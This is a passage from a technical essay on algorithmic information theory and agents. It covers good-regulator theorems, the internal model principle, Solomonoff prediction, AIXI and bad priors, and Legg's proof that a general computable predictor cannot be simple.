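For the machine without a switch, M(W:R) must be at least about Δ. This result is stronger than Ruffini's claim and involves no probabilities. The regulator's program and the readout x determine every signal the regulator sent, and undoing those signals recovers the original noise y. K(y|R) is therefore at most K(x) plus a constant, so R shares at least K(y) − K(x) = Δ bits of information with y, up to a constant. Since W computes y, R must share at least about that much information with W.

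The argument extends to machines that erase part of their noise. Suppose we know how the regulator's signals affect the machine, and at most 2^B different noise strings would lead to the same readout under this regulator. Then B more bits are enough to identify y, and, up to logarithmic terms,

M(W:R) ≥ Δ − B,

with the rule for the machine given throughout. B is zero for the machine without a switch and a million for the machine with one. It plays the same part here as the blind maximum in the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which is how much entropy an agent can remove without observing anything.

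This also explains how the thermostat can have a large Δ with a program of 100 bits. Suppose the log recorded the temperature exactly, and the room's response to heat were known. Anyone with the thermostat's program could work out from the log how much heat the weather had added or removed each minute, and calculate what the temperature would have been without the heater. B would be zero, so Δ could be at most about 100 bits. But the log records only whole degrees, and a vast number of different weeks of weather would produce the same log. Most of the 4,500 bits come from the weather's effects becoming too small to show up in the log.

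When B is zero, a regulator cannot make Δ large by learning. Suppose the machine's noise is a block of 1,000 random bits that repeats 1,000 times. A regulator with a short program could record the first block without acting on it, then cancel the other 999. The machine would be quiet for 999,000 of its million steps. But the readout would still contain the first block, so K(x) would be about 1,000 bits, the same as K(y), and Δ would be about zero. In Ruffini's setting, the regulator sees only the readout, so whatever it learns about the noise also counts towards K(x). Only information in its program from the start can make Δ large in this machine.

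Ruffini also argues that a regulator that keeps Δ large behaves as if it were trying to make the readout simple, because the coding theorem implies that Δ equals log₂(m(x)/m(y)) up to a constant. This apparent goal would be the regulator's objective, its policy would be the planner, and a positive M(W:R) would indicate a model. He considers these three the standard parts of an agent. He says that the objective is a way of representing the behaviour and not a mechanism, and that every deterministic regulator has a policy in this sense. Only the model, then, could distinguish an agent from other successful regulators, and the off switch shows that a large Δ doesn't guarantee that M(W:R) is more than a few bits.

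### A copy of the disturbance

The internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved in the 1970s, is a stricter result from engineering about regulators and models. It applies to controllers that reduce the error to zero over time for a whole class of disturbances, even if the controlled system changes slightly. As Ruffini explains, such a controller must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbances. A model here is a working part of the controller that follows the same dynamics as that process.

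Suppose a room loses heat at a constant rate of 3 units, and the heater supplies 2 units for every degree that the room is below its target. The temperature settles 1.5 degrees too low, because only an error of that size makes the heater supply 3 units. A controller that adds up past errors and sets the heater by the total can remove this error. The total keeps changing until the error is zero, and then it stays at the value that makes the heater supply 3 units. At zero error, the total follows the same rule as the constant disturbance, which is to stay the same. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls like a sine wave, the controller needs an oscillator with the same period.

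The built-in part can therefore be very small. The running total takes one line of code, and the controller learns the rate of heat loss from its errors. With the oscillator, the controller learns the size and timing of the wave, but a fixed linear controller needs the period built in. If a fixed procedure can read the copied dynamics from the controller, then by the information bound, the controller's program must be at least about as long as the shortest description of those dynamics. The program doesn't have to contain the particular disturbance.

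The principle doesn't apply to an ordinary on/off thermostat, because the thermostat doesn't contain a running total and the temperature it controls keeps cycling instead of settling on the target. Ruffini still counts it as a good regulator. The principle is strongest for linear systems whose rules don't change with time. Versions for nonlinear systems need further assumptions and usually guarantee success only near the desired behaviour.

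Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that both this principle and Conant and Ashby's theorem define "internal model" so loosely that systems without one qualify. On his account, a model must make predictions that represent variables in the target system, and the agent must be able to use those predictions to guide its behaviour. The running total shows why one might want a stricter definition. It has the same dynamics as a constant disturbance, but it is also just a sum of errors, and whether it predicts anything depends on how we interpret it.

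### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret any successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates when it receives new observations. They define a model as this interpretation, so it depends on the observer as well as on the regulator.

In this model, the agent and environment are deterministic systems that affect each other in discrete steps. An observer chooses a good set, the combined states of agent and environment that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a non-empty collection of combined states that lies inside the good set and that the system never leaves once it is there. This definition covers both a thermostat that regulates a room and an animal that regulates its own body temperature.

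Suppose success means keeping a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater off when it reads 24 degrees and on when it reads 20. One regulating set contains every combination of "on" with 20 to 23 degrees and "off" with 21 to 24. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is between 21 and 24.

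These beliefs also change sensibly. If the heater is on and the next reading is 24 degrees, the thermostat switches to "off", and its new belief includes 24 degrees. If the system starts in the regulating set, every step leads to another combination in the set, so the agent's new state is always compatible with the environment's new state. Each belief is a list of the states that are still possible, without probabilities, and it can be much vaguer than the thermostat's latest reading.

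The belief can also be trivial, which is how Virgo and colleagues explain agents that succeed without any apparent model. The regulator that presses the off switch needs only one internal state. If pressing the switch always works, the observer can interpret the regulator as believing that the noise could be anything. This belief never changes and contains no information about the noise.

Observers who choose different regulating sets can attribute different beliefs to the same agent. Virgo and colleagues hold that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are nonetheless real properties of the system. But an attributed belief can contain far more information than the agent does. Suppose a regulator always sends the same signal, which works only if the machine starts in one of a list of states that takes a million bits to describe. If the machine always stays in the state it started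 in, the observer can use the list as the regulating set and attribute to the regulator the belief that the machine is in one of those states. The regulator's program is only one line long, so the million bits are in the observer's description of the situation.

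## Can a simple agent do well in a complex environment by learning?

A simple agent can do well in many complex environments by learning, because the bound on complexity applies to its program and not to its memory. But it has to observe any information it needs that isn't built in, and until then it tends to make mistakes.

### An accounting rule for memory

Let p be the agent's program, o the record of everything it has observed, and m its memory. If the agent is deterministic, a fixed interpreter can compute m from p and o. By the limit on what processing can add, which *Algorithmic Statistics* also proves, the interpreter adds at most a constant. So

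I_K(m:μ) ≤ I_K(p,o:μ) + O(1).

Adding o to p can raise the shared information by at most the complexity of o, and so by at most its length in bits, written |o|. Hence, up to logarithmic terms,

I_K(m:μ) ≤ I_K(p:μ) + |o|.

The memory's information about the environment is therefore at most the built-in information plus the number of bits the agent has observed. If a task requires k bits of information about the environment and the program has b of them built in, the agent must observe at least k − b bits before it can do the task reliably.

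A simple agent may have to observe many more bits than it learns about its environment, because observations can be irrelevant. A delivery robot that spends a day recording static from a broken radio may store millions of bits without learning anything about the streets.

Anything the agent looks up also counts as an observation. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, list several ways to point to the text of *Hamlet*: the full text, a compressed file, a one-line command that downloads it, or just the title for a reader who has memorised the play. A program with an internet connection needs only the one-line command, but the text then arrives through the connection and is part of o. Access to more text doesn't always provide more information. Ebtekar and colleagues mention Jorge Luis Borges's fictional Library of Babel, which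 holds every possible 410-page book. Directions to one particular book would be about as complex as the book itself.

A prediction game shows how missing information leads to mistakes. A sequence repeats the same 20 coin tosses forever, and the agent guesses each toss before seeing it. Without built-in information about the tosses, the agent makes ten mistakes on average in the first 20 rounds. After that, it can copy the pattern and make no more mistakes. If its program contains the first 12 tosses, it makes four mistakes on average. No learning method can improve on these averages, because the tosses the agent has seen provide no information about the ones it hasn't.

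### Agents that choose at random

An agent might also toss coins, but like a designer's coin tosses, these can add information about the environment only by luck. Leonid Levin stated this principle as conservation inequalities, and *Proofs of conservation inequalities for Levin's notion of mutual information of 1974* (2019) proves them for infinite sequences as well. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) introduces the topic with the remark that guessing blindly does not seem "a good policy".

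Ebtekar and colleagues prove that if a program has an unlimited supply of random bits, its output contains, on average, no more information about a given string than the program's length, up to a constant. They also prove the stronger result that, if I is the information gained, the average of 2^I is at most 2 to the power of the program's length, up to a constant factor. An agent that guesses a 20-bit code by tossing coins has a 2^(−20) chance of getting all 20 bits right. This adds 2^20 × 2^(−20) = 1 to the average of 2^I, so a lucky guess is consistent with the theorem, but a method that regularly guesses well is not.

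The accounting rule therefore also holds for agents that choose at random, except that an agent may gain an extra k bits with probability on the order of 2^(−k). Random choices can still help by leading the agent to try something informative, but it then learns through observations, which the rule already includes.

### A lock that answers "higher" or "lower"

Suppose the lock with the 20-bit code treats each entry as a number between 0 and 1,048,575, and after each wrong entry indicates whether the code is higher or lower. As before, a short program can open it, by always entering the middle number of the remaining range. This takes at most 21 attempts, and about 19 on average. At the end its memory contains the code, which is 20 bits of information about the lock that were not in the program.

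All 20 bits come from the lock. On average, the agent receives 18 answers of "higher" or "lower", which provide 18 bits. The other two bits come from the number of attempts needed to open the lock, which varies with the code. Half the codes take 20 attempts, a quarter take 19, an eighth take 18, and so on.

Built-in information helps much less when the program can easily get it from the environment. Each built-in bit of information about the code now saves only one attempt, whereas it halved the number of attempts when the lock's only feedback was "yes" or "no".

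The difference in complexity between program and memory grows with the length of the code. For a code of 20,000 random digits, the same program needs about 20,000 attempts, or under six hours at one attempt per second. The program grows only by the few bits needed to specify the number 20,000, but its memory ends up with a complexity of about 20,000 bits. An agent that had to open this lock on the first attempt would need a program about 20,000 bits long.

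### Solomonoff's prediction method

The program for the lock was short partly because its designer knew how the lock worked. An agent that doesn't know what kind of environment it is in also needs a way to generalise from what it has seen.

Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate the problem with an unknown function that takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns a whole number in the same range. We observe that it returns 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are divided equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0, although most people would guess 0. A learner that treats all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about the output for 0, however many other values it sees. Past experience with other functions doesn't help, because the same argument applies to which function comes next. Every learner has to start with some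 preference among the possibilities.

Ray Solomonoff's method, from 1964, prefers environments with short programs. The environment μ produces a sequence of bits, possibly with some randomness, and the learner predicts each bit from those before it. Let ν(x) be the probability that an environment ν produces a sequence starting with x. The method mixes all environments that a program can generate:

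ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

As in Ruffini's theorem, each extra bit of description length halves an environment's weight. The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is ξ(x1)/ξ(x), where x1 is the sequence x followed by a 1. As more bits are observed, environments that assigned them low probability count for less in the prediction.

Solomonoff proved that the total error of these predictions is finite. If e_t is the difference between the predicted and the true probability of a 1 in round t, then

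E[e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2,

or about 0.35 K(μ), however long the sequence continues. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) gives the bound as half the natural logarithm of one over μ's weight, which comes to the same thing. The proof has three steps:

1. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so ξ(x) is at least 2^(−K(μ)) μ(x) for every x. The logarithm ln(μ(x)/ξ(x)) is therefore at most K(μ) · ln 2.
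2. The average of this logarithm is the sum, over all rounds, of the relative entropy between the true and the predicted probabilities. (Relative entropy is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.) The total relative entropy is thus at most K(μ) · ln 2, a limit that also appears in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*.
3. In each round, the squared distance between the two distributions is at most their relative entropy, as *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* shows. With only two symbols, this distance counts the same squared error twice, once for 0 and once for 1, so e_t² is at most half the relative entropy.

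For the repeating pattern of 20 tosses, K(μ) is about 20 bits if we leave out the fixed code, and the bound is about 6.9. A learner that predicts ½ for each of the first 20 tosses and is certain afterwards has a total squared error of 20 × 0.25 = 5.

If the environment is deterministic, we can also bound the number of mistakes. Suppose the learner always guesses the more likely bit. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half the remaining weight, because that much was on the wrong bit. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below μ's share, 2^(−K(μ)), so the learner makes at most K(μ) mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors on the order of K(μ). If a 1,000-bit program generates the binary digits of π, the learner will guess at most 1,000 of the infinitely many digits wrong.

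The learner doesn't need to know in advance which simple environment it is in. There may be as many as 2^1000 environments with programs of up to 1,000 bits, and the same learner makes at most 1,000 mistakes in each deterministic one. These mistakes can come late. A sequence of a billion zeros followed by ones has a short program, but the learner will almost certainly make a mistake when the ones begin. When the environment involves chance, even someone who knew μ would keep making mistakes. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* shows that the number of extra mistakes the learner makes grows only like the square root of the number that person would make.

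The learner could make many mistakes in a complex environment, but the bound is only a maximum. Ebtekar and colleagues instead compare the learner with a rival predictor. They measure each predictor's loss as the number of bits needed to encode the data using its probabilities. Up to a constant, the rival's loss is lower than the learner's by at most the information that the rival's program shares with the data. In the game with 20 tosses, a rival with the whole pattern built in has a loss about 20 bits lower than the learner's. Adding a million bits of irrelevant padding to the rival's program doesn't change this difference.

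Solomonoff's method has a short definition, but no program can carry it out exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually produce output and which run forever. It therefore shows what a learner could achieve with unlimited computing power, but not how well an actual program can learn.

### From prediction to action

Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's method from prediction to action in 2000 and called the resulting agent AIXI. Let V(π,ν) be the expected reward that policy π earns in environment ν, with later rewards counting for less. AIXI is the policy that maximises

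Σ 2^(−K(ν)) V(π,ν),

where the sum again covers all environments that a program can generate. The definition fits on one line, but AIXI cannot be computed either. Since K(π) exists only for computable policies, AIXI has no Kolmogorov complexity, and it would be misleading to call it a simple agent.

AIXI also has no guarantee comparable to Solomonoff's bound. A predictor sees the correct answer after every guess, and a wrong guess affects only that round, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, and one bad action can ruin everything that follows. If the lock jams after a single wrong entry, the answer "higher" arrives too late to help, and an agent can open the lock reliably only if all 20 bits are built in.

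The problem arises even in very simple environments. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses environments in which the first action leads either to "heaven", a reward of 1 forever, or to "hell", a reward of 0 forever. In one environment, action a leads to heaven and b to hell, and in another the reverse is true. Very short programs can compute both environments, but an agent that is sure to reach heaven in one is sure to reach hell in the other. An agent that tosses a coin has a 50% chance of reaching heaven in each. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has nothing to learn from before it acts.

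A weaker standard requires only that the agent eventually behave as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. According to Leike and Hutter, no policy achieves this in every computable environment. A still weaker standard requires it only on average over time. AIXI fails that standard too, though a variant that explores more can meet it. But Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard, because an agent can meet it by walking into a trap where nothing it does matters any more. The variant also has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

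One exception is an environment where the agent sees the full state and can always return to any state it has left, so it can recover from its mistakes. If the agent also plans further and further ahead as time passes, exploration eventually becomes worthwhile, and its expected reward approaches the best possible.

### How a bad prior can ruin AIXI

K and AIXI's initial weights, known as its prior, both depend on the choice of universal machine. Changing the machine changes the limit on mistakes for Solomonoff's predictor by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that the change can be disastrous for AIXI.

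The construction starts from any computable policy π, however bad, and a small number ε. It uses an environment that behaves like the usual mixture ξ as long as the agent follows π, but sends the agent to hell, where the reward is always 0, as soon as it does anything else. The new prior gives this environment a weight of ½ and ξ a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows π, both predict the same observations, so nothing the agent sees can change their relative weights. It keeps believing, with probability 1/(1 + ε), that deviating leads to hell. If average rewards lie between 0 and 1, deviating has an expected value of at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. As long as the agent expects more than ε from following π, it will never try anything else.

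For example, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets only every third bit right. With this prior, AIXI keeps following π and earns about 0.33 per round, while tossing a coin would earn 0.5. If ε is 0.01, the new prior reduces the weight of every ordinary environment by a factor of 200, as if each one's program were just under eight bits longer. In a deterministic environment, this would raise the limit on how many mistakes Solomonoff's predictor can make by fewer than eight. But AIXI keeps losing reward because it never collects the evidence that would reveal its error.

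Leike and Hutter also construct a prior that makes an agent with a finite lifetime indifferent between all policies. These results undermine Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments with universal weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the measure, but its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible if its machine is badly chosen. The measure's machine can also be chosen so that doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can.

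Leike and Hutter agree that the universal machines in their proofs are unnatural choices, but they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one, and they conclude that AIXI is a theory relative to the choice of machine. Ebtekar and colleagues propose giving the universal machine access to all the information we already have. This solves the problem for prediction, but their theorem doesn't cover actions, so it wouldn't help an agent whose prior keeps it from exploring. An agent that has to act needs a reasonable prior built in, because evidence can correct a bad prior only if that prior lets the agent look for the evidence.

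### How much time can past experience save?

Unlike the lock that jams, some tasks let the agent try as often as it likes. It might have to prove a theorem using a program that checks proofs, or write code that must pass a set of tests. Achille and Soatto (2025) study tasks of this kind in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*. If a solution exists, the agent can always find it by trying every possible answer, so missing information only makes the agent slower.

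Levin showed in 1973 that a single search procedure can solve every such task by running all programs in parallel and giving shorter ones more time. If a program of length l bits solves the task in time T, the search takes at most about 2^l × T. With a 30-bit solver that runs for one second, the search could take 34 years. If past experience lets the agent describe the same solver in 10 bits, the search takes at most about 17 minutes.

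Achille and Soatto generalise this to agents that generate solutions step by step, as language models do. A model ν assigns a probability ν(h) to each sequence of steps h. If h has T steps, the time to find it is

τ(h) = T / ν(h).

Dividing the length of the search by the probability of success keeps lucky guesses from counting as progress. An agent that guesses half of a code and searches for the rest has a much shorter search when it succeeds, but it succeeds proportionally less often, so the ratio stays the same.

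Let D be the data from earlier tasks, and ν(h|D) the probability that the model gives to h after learning from D. The number of steps T is the same before and after, so it cancels, and

log₂(speed-up) = log₂ ν(h|D) − log₂ ν(h) = I_ν(h:D).

Here I_ν(h:D) is the number of bits by which D shortens the model's description of h. Ten useful bits make the search about 1,000 times faster. As Achille and Soatto acknowledge, the theorem follows from simple algebra once they have defined time this way, so the result depends heavily on the definition. The theorem assumes that the agent can check every answer and that it searches systematically, switching between candidates instead of following each one to its end. It also doesn't count the time needed to compute ν.

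Achille and Soatto summarise the theorem by saying that the maximum speed-up is given by the algorithmic mutual information I_K(h:D). This is true, up to small terms, only if the model compresses solutions almost perfectly both before and after it sees the data. Suppose the solution is 1,000 zeros and the untrained model considers all strings of 1,000 bits equally likely. Training on strings of zeros could speed up the search by a factor of almost 2^1000. But 1,000 zeros have a complexity of only about ten bits plus a constant, and I_K(h:D) can't be much larger than that. Most of the gain therefore comes from correcting a poor model. Achille and Soatto use I_K(h:D) as a stand-in for the best result possible in the long run.

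With that caveat, they also derive a limit on what any amount of data can achieve. If the old and new tasks are independent samples from the same process q, the data can provide information about the new solution only through q. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most about K(q). They conclude that learning saves the most time when the process behind the data is complex. This is compatible with Solomonoff's bound, by which simple environments are the easiest to learn, because a learner in a simple environment has few bits to find out and experience can therefore save it little time.

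Can the savings continue to grow? They can if q has unlimited complexity, and Achille and Soatto assume that human-generated data behave this way. Under Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity in written language, the information shared by two successive stretches of text grows like n^β, where n is the length of each stretch and β is about 0.8. From a generalised form of this law, they derive

log₂(speed-up) ≈ T^β − βT / n^(1−β)

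for a solution of length T after training on n tokens, the word fragments that language models process. They estimate that solutions of 10,000 tokens call for about 100,000 training tokens, which they consider realistic for fine-tuning an existing model but too low for training a new one. By their own formula, however, 100,000 tokens provide only about half of the maximum log speed-up, and coming within 1% of it takes about 30 trillion. The formula also applies an average regularity of text to individual solutions, so it is a conjecture about learning in practice, not a proved limit.

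One known process obeys the law exactly in the long run. It starts with an endless list of yes-or-no facts, each settled once by a coin toss. A text mentions these facts at random, a few very often and most rarely, and gives the answer each time. An agent with a very short program can learn from this text by writing down each new fact and looking it up when it comes up again. With β = 0.8, a text 1,000 times as long mentions about 250 times as many different facts, so the agent's memory grows without limit while its program stays the same. If the agent guesses each answer before reading it, it will be wrong about half the time when a fact is new. It never stops making mistakes, but its error rate falls to about a quarter of its previous value each time the text becomes 1,000 times longer.

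## Can a computable learner be both simple and general?

Solomonoff's predictor has a one-line definition and makes few mistakes on any sequence with a short program, but no program can compute it. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether an actual program could be comparably simple and general. He proved that a program that learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits must be about n bits long, even with unlimited time, memory and data.

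In this setting, a predictor is a program that receives the bits seen so far and always halts with a guess for the next one. It learns a sequence if all its guesses are right after some point. It can make any finite number of mistakes before then, and it doesn't have to detect which mistake is its last. Legg considers only computable sequences, which are infinite sequences that some program can print bit by bit. The complexity K(ω) of a sequence ω is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

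Simple predictors can meet this standard on very complex sequences. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns a sequence of a million coin tosses followed by endless zeros. A slightly longer program that looks for repeating blocks learns a sequence that repeats the same million tosses forever. Both sequences have a complexity of about a million bits.

A short predictor can also learn every sequence generated by a list of programs, if a short program can generate the list and every program on it prints forever. The predictor follows the first program that agrees with the data so far and moves on when that program predicts wrongly. If the jth program generates the true sequence, the predictor makes at most j − 1 mistakes. But no such list covers all computable sequences.

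### A sequence that always does the opposite

For any predictor p, we can construct a sequence on which p is wrong every time. The first bit is the opposite of what p predicts without any data, and each later bit is the opposite of what p predicts from the bits before it. Since p always stops, we can always compute the next bit.

| Predictor | Sequence that defeats it |
|---|---|
| Always guess 0 | 11111111… |
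| Repeat the last bit (first guess 0) | 10101010… |
| Repeat the last bit but one (first two guesses 0) | 11001100… |

Other predictors can easily learn each of these sequences, but no predictor learns them all, because each has a sequence it can't learn. This is true even if p guesses at random, because the sequence's program can estimate which bit p is less likely to guess and print that one. So p does no better than tossing a coin.

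The program for the opposite sequence consists of p and a few lines that flip its guesses. The sequence's complexity is therefore at most K(p) + c, where c is the same for every predictor. Now suppose p learns every sequence of complexity up to n. The opposite sequence must then have a complexity above n, and so

K(p) > n − c.

### How close can a program get to this minimum?

Legg also constructs a predictor that nearly reaches the minimum. Some programs of up to n bits print forever, while others print a few bits and then get stuck. Let h be the number that print forever. The predictor has h built in, and guesses bit k + 1 as follows:

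1. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits.
2. It keeps those whose first k bits match the data.
3. It guesses the next bit of the first one in a fixed order, or a fixed bit if none match.

Suppose there are only three programs. A prints 010101… forever, B prints 0100 and then gets stuck, and C prints 1111… forever, so h is 2. The data come from A. To guess the fourth bit, the predictor waits until two programs have printed four bits. If these are B and C, it follows B and wrongly guesses 0. From the fifth bit on, B can't cause an error, because only A and C print that many bits. Without h, the predictor couldn't determine whether to keep waiting for B.

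Since h is below 2^(n+1), a program can store it in n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) bits, including the bits that mark where the number ends. The shortest predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n therefore has a length between

n − c and n + 1 + 2 log₂(n + 1) + c′,

where c′ is another constant. For n = 1,000, this is between 1,000 and 1,021 bits, apart from the constants.

Each predictor fails on some sequence, and a single sequence can make all short predictors fail. The program for this sequence runs every valid predictor shorter than n bits, finds the one with the fewest mistakes so far, and prints the opposite of its guess. For example, if the only predictors are "always guess 0" and "always guess 1", and ties go to the first, the program prints 101010… and both predictors are wrong half the time. In general, the predictor with the fewest mistakes makes another one in every round,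 so every predictor's total grows without limit. The program must contain the number of valid predictors, which makes the sequence's complexity n plus a term of order log n.

Legg introduces a second measure of complexity, K̇(ω), the length of the shortest predictor that learns ω. K̇(ω) exceeds K(ω) by at most a constant, and it can be much smaller than K(ω). The table leaves out fixed code.

| Sequence | K(ω) | K̇(ω) |
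|---|---|---|
| Binary digits of π | about 0 | about 0 |
| A million coin tosses, repeated forever | about 1,000,000 | about 0 |
| The sequence that defeats every predictor shorter than a million bits | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 |

A learner can get the million tosses by observing the sequence. The predictor in the last row has unlimited data and still needs a long program, so Legg concludes that the program must contain special information that no one can learn by observing the sequence.

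### Why Solomonoff's method is an exception

A program that generates the opposite of a predictor's every prediction has to run that predictor. No program computes Solomonoff's predictor, so the sequence that contradicts it isn't computable either, and Solomonoff's bound on mistakes doesn't cover it.

*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) presents Solomonoff's bound together with the negative theorems. It explains that a computer can only approximate the method's probabilities from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that prints the data. But there is never any information about how good the current approximation is, because a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may still print the next bit and change the prediction.

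Suppose an engineer cuts off the approximation after a fixed number of steps in each round, and the resulting predictor is 5,000 bits long. Because this predictor always stops, a program only a few lines longer can generate a sequence that it predicts wrongly in every round. Solomonoff's own predictor would make only about 5,000 mistakes on the same sequence, however long it continued.

Predictors that learn in the limit can also differ greatly in speed. Solomonoff's method mixes the predictions of all the hypotheses, whereas the predictor with h built in follows one program at a time. Legg and colleagues give error bounds for both approaches. If the true environment starts with weight w, the total error is at most ln(1/w) for the mixture and at most 21/w for a learner that always follows the most probable hypothesis. For an environment with a 20-bit program, and so a weight of 2^-20, the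 bound is about 14 for the mixture and about 22 million for the other learner. Some cases reach the second bound.

### What are the extra bits for?

In Legg's definition, a predictor has to stop on every input, including data that no program of up to n bits could have produced. A much shorter program is enough without this requirement, a case his paper doesn't consider. This program runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until one has printed the data so far and one more bit, and then it predicts that bit.

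If the data come from a program of up to n bits, that program will eventually print the next bit, so the predictor always answers. Only finitely many other programs are that short, and each one that doesn't print the same sequence eventually gets stuck or departs from the data. After that, it can't cause a wrong prediction. The predictor therefore learns every sequence of complexity up to n, and the only number it needs built in is n. For n = 1,000, that takes about 20 bits instead of 1,000.

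The opposite sequence doesn't refute this predictor, because its construction stops after finitely many bits. By then, the sequence has contradicted every program that could supply a guess, so the predictor never outputs another guess to reverse.

So the predictor needs the theorem's n bits to guarantee that it always answers. The number h provides this guarantee by setting how long to wait. An agent that has to act at every step needs a similar guarantee, and so does a predictor of real data. If the data include coin tosses, eventually no program of up to n bits will match them, and the shorter predictor will then run forever. A single predictor of this kind also can't cover every n. To answer on all computable sequences, it would have to answer on every finite string, and it would then fail on the sequence whose every bit is the opposite of its prediction.

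The missing information is about which programs halt. A learner that could always tell whether a program will print another bit could skip the programs that get stuck and predict with the first one that fits the data. Given that ability, a few lines of code would be enough to learn every computable sequence.

In *Computable universal online learning*, Kalociński and Steifer (2025) find a similar gap in a more general game. An adversary names a number, the learner guesses whether its label is 0 or 1, and the adversary then reveals the label. The labels must always fit some function in an agreed class, but the adversary can keep changing which function they fit. The learner succeeds if it makes only finitely many mistakes in every game.

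If the class consists of the functions that give exactly one number the label 1, the learner can guess 0 until that number appears, and it makes at most one mistake. When the class allows any finite number of 1s, every finite record fits some function in it, so the adversary can make every guess wrong.

Kalociński and Steifer prove that a program that always answers can learn a class exactly when another program can generate a suitable list of programs. Each program on the list must label every number. The list must include every function the adversary could in effect be using, meaning every function whose finite parts all fit the class. They also construct a class that a program can learn only if it is allowed to run forever on labels that don't fit the class. Another of their classes is learnable in principle but not by any program, although a program can list all its functions. The adversary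 can imitate functions outside that class, some of which are uncomputable.

Their theorem determines whether a suitable list exists, but not how long a program must be to generate it. There are finitely many sequences of complexity up to n, so a list always exists for them. By Legg's theorem, any program that generates this list must be about n bits long, because adding a few lines would turn it into a predictor for those sequences.

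### Powerful predictors that no proof can identify

For every n, there are predictors that learn every sequence of complexity up to n, because h has a correct value for each n. But Legg proves that, beyond some value of n, a given formal system cannot prove that any particular program is such a predictor.

The proof adapts the earlier argument about incompressible strings. This time the search program looks for a proof that "p learns every sequence of complexity up to n", for any p, and prints p. If it succeeds, K(p) is at most about s + 2 log₂ n, where s is the length of its fixed code. But a predictor this powerful has a complexity above n − c, which is a contradiction once n is large enough. (The argument relies on the system proving only true statements of this kind, which is a stronger condition than the consistency that the theorem asks for.)

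Legg estimates that the limit is on the order of 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine. If the limit were exactly 1,000 bits, s and c would add up to about 980 bits, or about 120 characters of code. The search program would probably be longer in an ordinary programming language, and the limit would rise by about as many bits. Adding axioms also raises the limit, by at most about the number of bits needed to describe them.

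For n = 1,000, h has 2^1001 possible values. One of them gives a working predictor, and someone could pick it by luck, but above the limit no proof in the system could confirm the choice. Testing wouldn't confirm it either, because a predictor that has passed any finite number of tests may still fail on later bits.

Legg concludes that the development of very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, and that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful learning algorithms. The second conclusion holds only for his sense of "powerful". The theorem doesn't rule out proving that an algorithm is good by another standard. For example, the one-paragraph proof that the 20-bit predictor works whenever the data have a short enough program is valid for every n.

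### Are ordinary environments this hard to learn?

A computable learner probably can't be both simple and general, because the hard sequences are extraordinarily slow to compute. Legg proves that one short predictor learns every sequence whose nth bit some program can print within 2^n steps, for all n beyond some point. After n bits of data, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps. It then finds the first program whose output matches the data and includes a next bit, and predicts that bit. It doesn't need h, because the time limit ensures that it always produces a prediction.

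This time limit allows 2^100 steps for the 100th bit, which would take a computer that performs a billion billion steps per second about 40,000 years. The same proof works with 2^(2^n) steps, or any other computable limit. A sequence that only long predictors can learn must therefore repeatedly take more steps to compute than such limits allow. A single short program can learn any deterministic environment that a physical computer could simulate at a useful speed.

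That program would be useless in practice. After 50 bits of data, it would run about 2^51 programs for 2^51 steps each, which would take the same computer about 160,000 years. Legg notes that limiting only the time for generating the sequence makes prediction in the limit trivial, and suggests that a realistic theory would also have to restrict the predictor.

The opposite sequences are also unusual because they depend on the predictor. Fair coin tosses have a 1 in 2^100 chance of contradicting a given predictor 100 times in a row. An opponent with a copy of the predictor's program could do it every time, for instance in a game where one player wins by matching the other's choice. The opponent would need slightly more computing time than the predictor, because it has to run the predictor and then flip the guess. Legg points out that flipping a bit takes so little computation that the theorem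 also holds for measures of complexity that count time or memory. The worst case is therefore a realistic concern for an agent whose opponents can simulate it, but much less so for an agent learning about the weather.

### From predictors to agents

Legg argues that the theorems also apply to reinforcement learning, because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. The bound carries over because each sequence can be turned into an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every correct guess, which adds only a constant to the sequence's complexity. An agent that eventually earns the full reward in every such environment of complexity up to n is a predictor in the earlier sense, so its program must have at least about n bits.

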